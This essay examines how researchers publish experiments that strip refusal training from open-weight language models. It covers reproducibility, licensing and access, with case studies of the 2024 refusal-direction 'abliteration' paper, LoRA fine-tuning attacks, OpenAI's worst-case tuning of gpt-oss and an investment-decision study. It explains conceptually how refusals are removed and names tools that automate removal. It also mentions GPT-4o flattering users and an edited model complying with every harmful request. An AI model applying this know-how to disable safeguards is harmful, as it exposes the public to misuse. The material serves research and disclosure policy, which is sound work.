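# Sharing safety-removal experiments on language models: reproducibility, licences and access

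## What a safety-removal experiment produces and what sharing each part allows

An open-weight language model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download and alter. The weights are billions of numbers that together determine what the model writes. Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen team publish models this way, mostly through Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets. Other developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access to the model as an online service.

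Developers usually train a chat model to refuse requests for things like malware or weapons instructions before they release it. That training changes the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them again. Safety removal means altering a model so that it no longer refuses requests it was trained to refuse. Some people do this by training the model further. Others look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies refusal, and suppress it. Researchers represent this pattern as a list of numbers called the refusal direction. Suppressing such a pattern is called ablation, and practitioners call ablating refusal "abliteration".

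Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that thousands of open-weight text models tuned specifically to disable safeguards already circulate. They expect no lasting technical fix, because enough further training can undo any model's safeguards and a defence can at most make the work onerous. Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model after release. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

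A researcher who has removed a model's refusals must decide what to publish, and nobody can reverse that decision. Other scientists will want enough material to check the work, but everyone else can also download whatever the researcher posts for them.

### Why researchers want edited models

Much of the demand for altered models comes from people who build defences and need models to test them on. Some try to train models whose refusals survive tampering, and others write detectors that flag an altered model. It helps if they all use the same altered models, since otherwise a defence may look strong only because its makers tested it on a weak edit. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) gives this as one of two reasons for releasing most of the edited models from its comparison of older and newer model releases.

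Auditors also need to test altered models. Testing a model as its developer released it shows little about what a person with the weights can get from it, because that person can switch off any external filter and edit out the refusals. Casper and colleagues therefore call for tampering evaluations, in which testers alter a model and then measure what it will do.

Removing refusals may also change unrelated behaviour. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), researchers gave the same decision task to original and edited versions of a Gemma model and a Qwen model. They recorded each model's stance, its stated confidence and the risks it named. Such a study can start only after someone has made an edited model and confirmed that it is the correct one. The researchers tested each version for refusals and recorded checksums of the weights, which are short file fingerprints that show whether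 two copies are identical.

None of this strictly requires releasing the edited models to the public. Defence testers and auditors each need a copy, but they could apply for one or, with some skill, make one. The scientific case for open release is that it is convenient and lets everyone measure the same model. The strength of that case depends on how closely a second team could reproduce the model without a copy of it.

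### The parts and what each gives away

An experiment of this kind leaves seven sorts of material behind, and a researcher can publish any of them without the others.

| Part | What a second researcher can check | What a misuser gains |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate results: refusal rates, test scores | Whether the figures agree with each other and with other studies | Knowledge that removal works on a given model |
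| Model responses: the text the models wrote | Whether the labels and statistics are right | Any harmful text among the responses |
| Code | Whether the program does what the paper describes | A working method, for someone able to run it |
| Configuration: settings, software versions, random seed | Whether the same run gives the same result | Time saved in searching for settings |
| Refusal direction | Whether this pattern governs refusing in the original model | The key ingredient for altering that one model |
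| Adapter: a small file of changes loaded on top of the original model | How the edited model behaves | The edited model, after one extra download |
| Edited weights: the full set of parameters after the change | Every measurement, on the model the authors measured | A model that is ready to run |

Responses are awkward to share because, when an edited model complies with a harmful request, its answer is both the evidence a sceptic needs to read and the text a misuser wants. Young published the automatic judges' labels for every model's response to every prompt, but keeps the responses to harmful prompts in private storage. A second researcher can use the labels to recompute each refusal rate and redo the statistics, but would need the responses to check whether the judges labelled them correctly.

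When the task is harmless, researchers can publish a model's outputs without helping anyone misuse it. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* releases all 21,600 model outputs, the prompt and every analysis script, so a reader can regenerate each table and confidence interval in the paper. This was possible because the study examined how edited models make decisions. Researchers who have to show a model complying with harmful requests cannot publish its outputs as freely.

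Code and configuration are most useful for reproducing an experiment when they are shared together. Code alone doesn't show which data and settings the researchers chose, and *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (National Academies, 2019) points out that such choices, made throughout a study, can affect its results. For someone intent on misuse, code that anyone can run on a new model is more useful than a configuration, which mostly saves a search that the code could repeat.

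### Ten kilobytes and 54 gigabytes

These parts differ enormously in size. Computers commonly store each number in a language model in 2 bytes. A refusal direction of 5,000 numbers then takes

5,000 × 2 bytes = 10,000 bytes, or about 10 kilobytes,

while a model with 27 billion parameters takes

27,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 54,000,000,000 bytes, or about 54 gigabytes.

The model is 5.4 million times larger than the direction. The figures are close to those of a real system, Qwen3.8-27B, for which Qwen lists 27 billion parameters and a hidden dimension of 5,120. The hidden dimension is how many numbers the model uses internally to represent each piece of text, and a direction has the same length. A direction for this model would fill 10,240 bytes, about as much as four pages of plain text. An adapter for a model of this size falls in between, at between a few megabytes and a couple of hundred.

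The original developer has already published almost all of the 54 gigabytes, and the experiment added only a small part. A researcher who posts the direction but withholds the edited weights therefore withholds very little, because a reader can download the original model from its developer and combine the two. Much the same is true of an adapter, and even of code that can compute the direction afresh from the original model. Young describes this kind of editing as light enough to run on a single graphics processor.

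Withholding the large file still stops people who can download and run a model but cannot edit one, and they probably far outnumber the people who can do both. This protection relies on the effort and skill that editing takes, so it weakens as tools get easier to use. Publishing only the small file of changes limits access more effectively if the developer gives the original weights only to approved applicants, because the changes are useless to everyone else.

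### Three ways to check a result

Researchers use "reproducible" for several different checks. The National Academies committee used *reproducibility* to mean getting consistent results from the original data and code, and *replicability* to mean getting them in a new study that gathers its own data. A third term, *generalizability*, covers how far a result holds in other settings. Usage elsewhere is inconsistent. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replication" in 2020, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology*. Because the terms vary in meaning, it is safer to describe which check was done.

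One way for a second researcher to check the experiment is to rerun the statistics on the published responses or labels and see whether the tables come out the same. This catches mistakes in arithmetic and statistical reasoning. It requires no edited model, and no harmful text if the labels are enough, but it cannot show that the models behaved as recorded.

Another way to check a result is to re-run the experiment from its configuration, applying the same code and settings to the original model and measuring the outcome. The National Academies committee expected near bitwise agreement in many such cases, but Young found that some edited models drifted when rebuilt from stored configurations on different hardware. This is the other reason Young gives for releasing the weights. If a re-run produces a slightly different model, a small difference in refusal rate is hard to interpret, because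 it could come from the rebuild or from an error in the original study.

Anyone who has the edited weights can confirm that the model refuses as rarely as reported. The weights alone are not enough to check that the paper's method produced the model, which also requires the code and configuration. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) sets out four degrees of reproducibility according to what a team shares: a description only, a description with code, a description with data, or all three. A safety-removal experiment adds the edited model to this list, which is a result of the experiment and can also be used for further measurements.

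The same paper also points out a limit to sharing everything. Running the same code on the same data is more likely to give the same answer, but that answer may still be wrong if the code or data contain a mistake. It is therefore useful to replicate the finding on other models, with new prompts and preferably new code. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) divides replication into two kinds: direct replication, where an independent team keeps the experimental design but changes the implementation, and conceptual replication, where the team tests the same hypothesis with a redesigned experiment.

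Replication requires the least from the original team, which only has to describe clearly what it did. How much to share therefore depends on the claim. Other teams can use their own models to test the claim that refusal in many chat models depends on a single direction, and the first team's edited weights add little. But testing the claim that one particular edited model still refuses a tenth of harmful requests requires that model or a very close rebuild.

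### Three kinds of licence

A researcher who wants to share an edited model has to check the original model's licence, whatever the scientific case for sharing it. Three kinds of licence are relevant.

- **Permissive licences** allow anyone to redistribute modified copies without limits on use. Apache-2.0 is the usual example, and NVIDIA's *Qwen3.8 27B* catalogue page lists it for the Qwen model above. It asks for little more than a copy of the licence and a notice of the changes.
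- **Research-only licences** allow modified copies for some purposes. Under the Mistral Research Licence, which covers Mistral-Small-2409, people may distribute altered versions for non-commercial research.
- **Use-restricted licences** allow copying and modification but forbid listed uses. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) grants broad rights and then binds the user to a separate policy, Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025). Among the acts that policy rules out is any action "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures".

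*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 had permissive licences, including 223 models under Apache-2.0. Another 17.8% had custom licences with built-in use restrictions, such as Llama's. Google's Gemma models, which made up 3.4% of the sample, came with a separate use policy.

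Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen models, but the model cards do not mention it, and most of the models are released under Apache-2.0. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache-2.0 grants such broad and unconditional rights that it leaves no room for use limits added from outside, and that the licence will often override them. If they are right, a researcher who edits a Qwen model released under Apache-2.0 can rely on the licence and largely disregard the policy.

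### Whether a direction is a derivative of the model

Licences of this sort were written for whole models. They are easiest to apply to edited weights, which keep nearly all of the original model's numbers unchanged. A direction contains none of those numbers, because the researcher gets it by running the model and measuring its internal activity. A configuration is even further removed from the original, since it names the model and lists some settings. Whether the licence's conditions apply to these small files depends on what counts as a derivative.

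Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) applies its conditions to the "Llama Materials", any portion of them and "any derivative works thereof". Neither it nor the Llama 4 agreement defines derivative works, so a reader has to rely on copyright law. In the United States, as *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) explains, a derivative work combines new authorship with that of an existing work, which is "recast, transformed, or adapted". Translations and film adaptations qualify. A direction seems more like a word count of a novel, which someone can only make from the novel but which does not retell the story. The argument for treating a direction as a derivative work is that it is useful only with one model, mainly for making an altered version of that model.

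Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the Gemma models before Gemma 4, define derivatives in more detail. "Model Derivatives" are modifications to Gemma, works based on Gemma, and any other machine learning model made to perform similarly by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights, operations or outputs. A direction modifies nothing until someone applies it, and it is not a machine learning model, so only the second category could cover it. The phrase "works based on Gemma" is loose enough to include a direction and possibly a configuration tuned to a Gemma model.

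The same document also allows the opposite argument, because Google excludes outputs from the definition and describes an output as the "information content output" that results from operating or otherwise using Gemma. Measurements of a model's internal activity result from operating it, so the wording does not rule them out as outputs. But it is doubtful that they are outputs in the intended sense, since the word normally means the final text. An adapter is closer to a modification than a direction is, because it consists of the changes themselves.

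If a direction is a Model Derivative, whoever posts it must pass on Google's use restrictions in an enforceable form, supply a copy of the agreement and include a notice file, even though the direction is only 10 kilobytes of numbers. If it is a derivative work of Llama, they must include a copy of Meta's agreement and prominently display "Built with Llama".

It is also unclear whether anyone owns the weights that a licence covers. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that model weights are largely not copyrightable, so there may be nothing to license. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues instead that weights can be a copy or derivative of the training data, and that a fine-tuned model is a derivative work of the model it started from. Chae and colleagues report that there is no settled precedent.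 They add that models can have far more varied derivatives than ordinary software, for which terms such as "modification" and "linking" have fairly clear meanings.

If Henderson and Lemley are right, Meta's undefined phrase is weakened more than Google's defined one, because its meaning depends on copyright law. Google's definition could still work as a contract term. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and Henderson and Lemley note that courts in some jurisdictions will not enforce a promise not to copy something that copyright does not protect. They also found that, as of late 2024, no model creator had sought damages or an injunction against violators. In its legal notice over edited Llama models, Meta asserts rights that no court has yet tested.

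For use-restricted models, whether a researcher may publish does not depend only on what counts as a derivative. Meta's policy also forbids users to "facilitate" the removal of safety measures. Someone who accepted the Llama 4 terms and then posted a direction could breach that clause even if the file is not a derivative, because the clause covers the person's conduct.

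## The 2024 refusal-direction paper: publishing the method and the code

In October 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish showed in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that a low-cost form of further training, which produces an adapter, could remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 chat models. They tested the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, on 783 harmful requests of their own. Meta's version refused 744 and the altered version refused 5. The researchers wanted to warn developers that safety training does little to prevent misuse once the weights are public, but they withheld most of what would have helped anyone else remove the refusals.

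In a short section on ethics and disclosure, the researchers explain what they held back. They kept the edited weights private and took standard security precautions against theft because they worried that someone might misuse the model directly. They also withheld the training dataset and the exact method, out of concern that someone might repeat the work and misuse the resulting model. They offered to share their test requests with anyone who asked.

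Readers could not directly check the figure of 5 refusals, because the paper prints only a selection of the largest model's 886 responses. The team counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. A human annotator then read all 886 responses, including 103 about copyright, to catch refusals that the search had missed.

The general claim was much easier to test, because anyone could train a Llama 2 model further and check the result. Lermen and colleagues mention another 2023 study that reached similar results with smaller models. Withholding the materials therefore barely weakened the paper's main claim, though readers had to take its exact numbers on trust.

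### What the 2024 team put online

In late April 2024, a team led by Andy Arditi announced a simpler way to remove refusals and released demonstration code that anyone could run. The full paper followed in June, and the team presented it in December at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that suppressing one direction in a chat model's internal activity largely stops it from refusing harmful requests, while adding that direction makes it refuse harmless ones.

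The researchers found a refusal direction in all 13 chat models they tested, which ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Five were Llama models from Meta, four were Qwen models, two were Gemma models from Google and two were Yi models from the Chinese company 01.AI.

The two teams made different choices about what to share:

| Part | Lermen and colleagues | Arditi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
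| Aggregate results | Yes | Yes |
| Model responses | A selection in the paper | A selection in the paper |
| Test requests | One public set, and their own set on request | Public sets, with a list of their licences |
| Examples of harmful answers used for training | No | The method needs none |
| Exact method | No | Yes, with code |
| Edited weights | No | No |

Like the 2023 team, Arditi and colleagues did not release their edited weights, but they published what others would need to repeat the work. The 2023 team's main precaution was to withhold its training dataset, which does less to slow down copying now that the newer method works without one. In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on a dataset they had built and confirmed that this removes refusals very effectively. They remarked that the training is straightforward but that building a good dataset takes real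 effort, which their own method avoids.

### Whether the claim needed the code

The case for publishing code depends on how hard it would be to check the finding without it. Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as more an existence proof than a careful study of how best to find a refusal direction. Other researchers can test an existence proof by writing their own code and running it on their own models, and a success would be more convincing than one that relied on the original code.

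The authors say that their method for choosing a refusal direction relies on several heuristics and is probably not the best one. If a second team wrote its own program and found no direction, it could not easily tell whether the finding or its own program was wrong. With the original code, it can compare the two programs step by step.

In one of the paper's tests, the edited version of the smallest Llama 2 model complied with either 22.6% or 79.9% of harmful requests, depending on a single choice in the test setup. The paper reports both figures and explains the difference. A team working from a brief summary might have got either result and thought it had refuted or confirmed the paper.

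Arditi and colleagues also made their work easier to repeat in other ways. They generated text without random sampling, so the same input should give the same output. They scored the responses with a list of refusal phrases, which they published, and a safety classifier that Meta had already released, so another team could use the same measures.

Other researchers didn't need the edited weights for any of this, because they could download all 13 original models from the models' developers. The code was enough to repeat the measurements, though results could differ slightly between computers, as Young later found when rebuilding edited models.

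The paper leaves open some questions of interpretation that more sharing would not settle. The authors say that the name "refusal direction" describes what the pattern does, and that the pattern might actually represent a concept such as harm or danger. They also caution that the finding may not hold for larger models, or for proprietary models whose weights only their developers can examine.

### The authors' case for publishing

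When the team announced the finding in April, it said it saw no new risk in publishing. People could already train away a model's refusals at low cost, and developers had published the base model behind every chat model in the study. A base model is the version before chat and safety training, and it has not learned to refuse.

In the paper, the authors acknowledged that the method "marginally lowers the bar" for removing safeguards from open-weight models, but said it does not substantially change the risk of releasing such models. They estimated that it could alter a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing. Lermen and colleagues had spent less than $200, including the cost of generating their training data.

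The cost fell by a large proportion, but $200 would not have stopped anyone with a serious purpose. The work required changed more, since a person no longer had to assemble harmful examples or train anything. This mattered most to people with some technical skill and limited patience, who probably outnumber those with the expertise to train a large model well.

The authors also argued that publishing a simple demonstration helps policymakers and researchers reach the scientific consensus they need on how fragile current safeguards are. A developer that knows its model's refusals are easy to remove can account for this before releasing the model.

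Their argument covers the finding and the code together, but publishing the finding already warns developers, and the code adds little to that warning. The code mainly helps people who want to repeat the edit, whether to check it or to use it. However, the mathematics takes up only a few lines, and a competent programmer could have written a working version from the paper. Withholding the code would probably have caused a short delay and made the result harder to check.

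### Thirteen models and their licences

Arditi and colleagues list the licence of every model and dataset they used. Only the two Yi models had a permissive licence, Apache-2.0. They list the four Qwen models under a research licence, the two Gemma models under Google's own terms, and the other five under Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences.

If the team had released all 13 edited models, it would have had to satisfy each of these licences. For the Gemma models, for instance, that would have meant passing on Google's ban on harmful uses. Attaching this ban to a model edited to stop refusing harmful requests would have been odd but not contradictory, since the ban binds the user and the refusals were only one way of enforcing it.

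Releasing code avoided most of these difficulties. The code contains none of the developers' parameters, and anyone who runs it must first download a model and accept its terms. A general program of this kind seems unlikely to be a derivative of any of the 13 models.

Publishing code may still breach terms that restrict conduct, such as the clause in Meta's Llama 4 policy on facilitating the removal of safety measures. Meta wrote that policy in 2025, so it did not affect this 2024 paper.

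### What other people did with the method

Other people took up the method quickly. By July 2024, *Badllama 3* had tested it on two Llama 3 models alongside two other techniques. A developer known as FailSpy turned the finding into a software library, according to *what does abliteration actually cost*. People also began to publish edited models, which Arditi and colleagues had not done. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* put the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at about 600 in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026.

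Models without refusals were available before the paper. Eric Hartford released one on Hugging Face in 2023, trained on data with the refusals filtered out. This supports the paper's point that people could already remove refusals. But NPR also cites research from a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that abliterated models on Hugging Face now outnumber models altered in other ways. Because abliteration overtook all other methods within two years, it seems to have made removing refusals more than marginally easier.

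It is unclear how much of this growth the paper caused. Some people who publish abliterated models would otherwise have removed refusals by further training. Later programs such as Heretic, which automates the edit, also made it accessible to people who could not have used the original code. The paper's other claim has held up better. Even without the paper, a developer that released weights in 2024 had to assume that someone would remove the refusals.

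People who build and test safeguards have also used the method. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025), researchers applied it to 20 systems and gave the original and edited versions of each the same 100 prompts, some harmful and some harmless, to learn which kinds of safety training still worked after the edit. Other researchers have found that ablation defeats some safeguards designed to withstand further training, the kind of attack Lermen and colleagues used. The designers had overlooked ablation, which is simpler.

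Aashiq Muhamed, Mona Diab and Virginia Smith at Carnegie Mellon University have built a defence against ablation that edits a model's weights (Voss, 2026, *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks*). In their tests on Llama 3, it cut the success rate of a standard ablation attack from 85% to 1.8%. It was less effective against Heretic, whose success rate fell from 88.7% to 18%. In their benchmarks, it took 30 to 450 times fewer resources to set up than defences that rely on training.

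Publication therefore helped defenders as well as people who wanted to remove refusals. But a developer has to apply such a defence before releasing a model, because people who have already downloaded an unprotected version can keep editing it.

### The GPT-2 precedent

Researchers had debated how to publish risky AI work for several years before 2024. The best-known precedent was OpenAI's staged release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading news, spam and impersonations, so it published only a small version in February. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

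This approach, known as staged release, gave OpenAI time to see what people did with a weaker model before it published a stronger one, and gave outside researchers time to study the risks. It could not stop others from catching up. In August 2019, two researchers from Brown University published their own model, the same size as the full GPT-2.

Arditi and colleagues could not have staged their release in the same way, because their method has no weaker version. Code that edits a model with 1.8 billion parameters will also edit one with 72 billion, given enough computing power. If they had published results for the small models first, readers would have learned how to edit the large ones too.

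The team could have published the finding first, given the code to researchers who asked for it, and opened it to everyone some months later. Instead, they released the demonstration code with the first announcement, before the full paper. A staged release would have been more cautious, but the delay probably wouldn't have achieved much, because developers had no fix ready that April and a few months would have been little time to produce one.

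### Whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued more generally in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that publishing research can help both people who want to cause harm and people who want to prevent it, and that which group it helps more depends on the field. In computer security, publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more, because the software's maker can send users a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume the same of their own work.

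One question in their analysis is whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway. Arditi and colleagues have a good case on this point, because attackers already had a cheap way to remove refusals and several groups were studying directions inside language models. Someone else would probably have found the method before long.

It also matters which side can better use the knowledge. Attackers could apply this method immediately, while defenders first had to understand why refusal depended on so little of the model and then design training that avoided the weakness.

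The strongest objection to the comparison with computer security is that developers had no known fix when the finding came out. They also cannot recall open-weight models, so whatever defenders learned could protect only future models.

By this test the decision to publish was defensible, but it depended almost entirely on the claim that attackers gained little. If the team had found the first practical way to remove refusals, the same considerations would have favoured waiting. The test also draws a sharper distinction between the finding and the code than the team did. Defenders needed to know that the weakness existed, while the code saved attackers and defenders the same amount of work.

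### What recommendations and conferences ask of authors

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, took a different approach in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). Its recommendations deal with how people decide about publishing. It asks researchers to discuss the possible harms of their work openly, research leaders to review those harms early in a project, and conferences to consider them in peer review and set up a separate process for papers with unusual risks.

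The 2024 paper follows these recommendations by naming the harm, estimating how much the method adds to it and explaining why the authors published the method. But the recommendations do not determine what a team should release. Lermen and colleagues also discussed the risks openly, and they made the opposite decision about the method.

The NeurIPS checklist, which authors had to include with their 2024 submissions, is more specific. One question is whether they have described safeguards for releasing "data or models that have a high risk for misuse", such as the usage rules, restricted access and safety filters suggested in the guidance. Another is whether they have credited the models and datasets they used and respected the licences. Arditi and colleagues provide the information needed to answer this second question in their paper's licence list.

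The safeguards question does not mention code or methods. A team that releases a program for making edited models can therefore reasonably conclude that the question does not apply, although a team that releases an edited model must think about access. NeurIPS encourages authors in the same checklist to publish code so that others can reproduce their results. It kept the same wording in 2025.

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, required a statement of broader impact in 2024 and gave authors a stock sentence to use if they saw nothing that needed special discussion. A paper on removing safeguards would need more than that sentence, but a statement about the work as a whole could still omit why its authors released the code or withheld the weights. Asking about each part separately would have exposed the gap in the 2024 paper's reasoning, and the authors could have answered in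 a few sentences.

### Arditi's view in 2026

Arditi expressed some doubt about edited models in November 2026, saying "I honestly feel a bit torn" in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The article is about whether Hugging Face should allow abliterated models on its site, so he was talking about distributing edited weights, not retracting the decision to publish the method.

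Arditi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the risk of misuse from the models of the time might be relatively low but could become significant in the near future. This part of their argument has held up less well than the rest. Stokel-Walker reports that by September 2026, Anthropic had found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request.

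People can still remove refusals by other means, but making removal slightly easier matters more when the edited model can help someone break into a computer. A team that found an even simpler method today would need a stronger justification for publishing its code than Arditi and colleagues gave in 2024.

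## Studies that report results and keep or omit the edited model

The 2024 team kept its edited weights private, but anyone could remake them with its code. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 report how altered models behaved but do not supply the models, so readers who want one must make it or find it elsewhere.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), OpenAI altered its own gpt-oss-120b before releasing it, to estimate how dangerous other people could make it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), Anthropic tested a competitor's model, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai). Anthropic made an edited version but does not appear to have released it, since *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes the study in detail and mentions no release.

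The other two studies used edited models that others had already put online. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, by the independent researcher Aleksander Fafuła, is about investment decisions. *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), by the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, announces the results of a benchmark that tested 27 models, two of them edited, with terrorism-related requests.

| Study | Who made the edited models | What readers received | What readers did not receive |
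|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | OpenAI, from its own model | Test scores and an outline of the training | The altered weights and the detailed procedure |
| Fasano and colleagues | Anthropic, from Z.ai's model | Test results | The edited weights, judging by Vonk's account |
| *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* | A third party | All outputs, the prompt, the preregistration, the analysis scripts and file fingerprints | The background material the models read |
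| Tech Against Terrorism | Third parties | Percentages | The responses and the names of the edited models |

Licence conditions on modified copies had little effect on these choices because the researchers published scores and text instead of weights, and because OpenAI owned the model it altered.

### Checking 21,600 investment decisions

In Fafuła's study, each model played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether a share on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. It based its prediction on notes from four analysts and the transcript of a debate, all written by an earlier stage of the same AI system. Weekly share movements are close to random, so a consistent difference between two models would reflect their inclinations rather than their skill.

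The study covers 60 shares over 18 weeks, and each model made every decision five times:

60 × 18 × 5 = 5,400 decisions per model, or 21,600 for the four models.

The original Gemma and Qwen models never refused the task, so the edit had no refusals to remove, and any change in the models' decisions was a side effect. The table shows the change from the original model to the edited one, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

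| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions predicting a rise | +12.2 points (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Length of the model's case against its own decision | +4.0 words (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 words (7.1 to 7.7) |
| Words expressing uncertainty, per 100 words of that case | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |

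Both edited models were more optimistic than the originals. The edited Gemma predicted a rise about 660 more times in 5,400 decisions than the original. Confidence rose in one edited model and fell in the other, although the change in Gemma was tiny. None of the four models showed any skill at picking shares.

A reader can check the first row by counting each model's predicted rises in the published database and subtracting. Checking the confidence intervals takes more work, because it requires running Fafuła's script or writing a similar one. The script recalculates the difference 5,000 times to measure how much it varies, each time using 18 weeks drawn at random from the original 18, with repeats allowed.

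Because the models' text is public, readers can also redo the analysis with a different word list. The result for uncertainty depends on which words are counted, and Fafuła settled on a list only after the run. Adding words such as "although" and "but" changes Gemma's decrease of 0.95 to an increase of 0.43, while Qwen's result is still a decrease.

The edited models were more optimistic than the originals even in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. Both versions were given the same material, so the rise in share prices over most of the period is unlikely to explain the difference. Anyone with the database and a record of the index can confirm these figures.

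### Recomputing and regenerating

All these checks recompute results from existing outputs. To regenerate the outputs, outsiders would have to give the same material to the same models and collect new decisions. They can't do this because the analysts' notes and the debates belong to a proprietary system and Fafuła did not publish them.

Recomputing can miss faults like the one in Fafuła's first run. The edited Gemma model came with an outdated template, the file that arranges instructions and questions into the form a model expects. The template garbled the instructions, so the edited model received different text from the original model. Fafuła found the fault by comparing the exact text each model received, then discarded the run and collected all 5,400 decisions again with the correct template.

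If Fafuła had missed the fault and published the first run, readers who recomputed the tables would have got matching figures, even though some of the difference might have come from the template and not from the removal of refusals. A reader would have had to inspect the instructions sent to each model or run the experiment again to find the problem.

An earlier pilot had a similar weakness because its original and edited models had gone through different compression software. The edited model's answers seemed to no longer express doubt, but this effect did not appear with uncompressed models. Over five attempts at the same question, answers disagreed in 45% of cases in the pilot and 5% to 9% in the final study.

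Fafuła also published the preregistration, a plan written before the data came in, with three main predictions. The prediction of greater optimism held. Another was about how often the models would state low confidence, but almost no decisions fell below the planned threshold. The third was about uncertainty words, and Fafuła reports it as exploratory because the word list was late. A reader with only the final tables could not tell which results Fafuła had predicted and which emerged from looking at the data.

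### Relying on someone else's edited models

Because one third party, huihui-ai, made and published the edited versions of both Gemma and Qwen, Fafuła attributes their opposite changes in confidence to the original models. If different people had edited them, the contrast might have come from different editing methods. Fafuła also tested models that people download, rather than versions made specially for the study.

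Because huihui-ai has not fully disclosed its procedure, nobody can rebuild the edited models from the originals with certainty, and the study cannot establish whether its effects come from ablation in general or from huihui-ai's way of doing it. Fafuła lists this among the limitations and suggests repeating the test with another publisher's models.

If Fafuła had edited the models, the method would have been fully known, but Fafuła would have had to decide whether to publish the edited models. Fafuła avoided that decision by using models that were already public, but this left other researchers dependent on huihui-ai keeping them online.

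The checksums that Fafuła recorded cover the weights, settings and template files, so anyone who later downloads an edited model can confirm that it is the one in the study. Nobody can reconstruct a file from its checksum, so a checksum doesn't help someone who wants to misuse a model, but it also can't replace the file. If huihui-ai or Hugging Face removes the model, researchers may no longer be able to get it.

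A checksum also gives no information about how a model behaves. Fafuła used only six sensitive prompts to confirm that the labels "original" and "edited" were right. The original models refused all or nearly all of them, and the edited models refused at most one in six (0% to 17%). Six prompts are enough to catch a mislabelled file but too few to measure how often the edited models still refuse, and Fafuła does not present the test as such a measurement.

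### OpenAI's worst-case estimate

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that refused almost no unsafe requests and was still about as good at answering general science questions as the original. They then trained other versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

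The biology version beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored lower on the others. The hacking version did no better than o3, and neither could complete any of the exercises on simulated computer networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered models stayed below "High", the level at which OpenAI considers a model to significantly increase the risk of severe harm. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss in August 2025.

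Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that describing their training could help attackers. They gave only an outline, judged that the value of openness outweighed the remaining risk, and kept the altered weights private.

The case for keeping the biology version private is stronger than for most edited models. It improved partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became better at biology. Other people can remove refusals cheaply, but few could repeat the additional training, for which OpenAI used its own software and private data. The case is weaker for the hacking version. The original model never refused the hacking tests, and the extra training did not clearly change the scores, so an attacker would have gained little over the public model.

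Anyone can download gpt-oss-120b and try to make a more dangerous version. OpenAI claims, roughly, that even a well-funded attacker could not get much more out of the model. One clearly stronger version would disprove this, but a failed attempt would be much weaker evidence for it, because most outsiders have less money and poorer data than the attacker OpenAI imagined. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short of the maximum themselves, since their training sets were fairly small and they gave the model only basic tools.

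An exact repeat might not match the team's scores either. The team worked on a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, which it describes as similar in capability to the model OpenAI released. Outsiders have to start from the released model, so they could not tell whether a small difference in scores came from the starting point or from the training.

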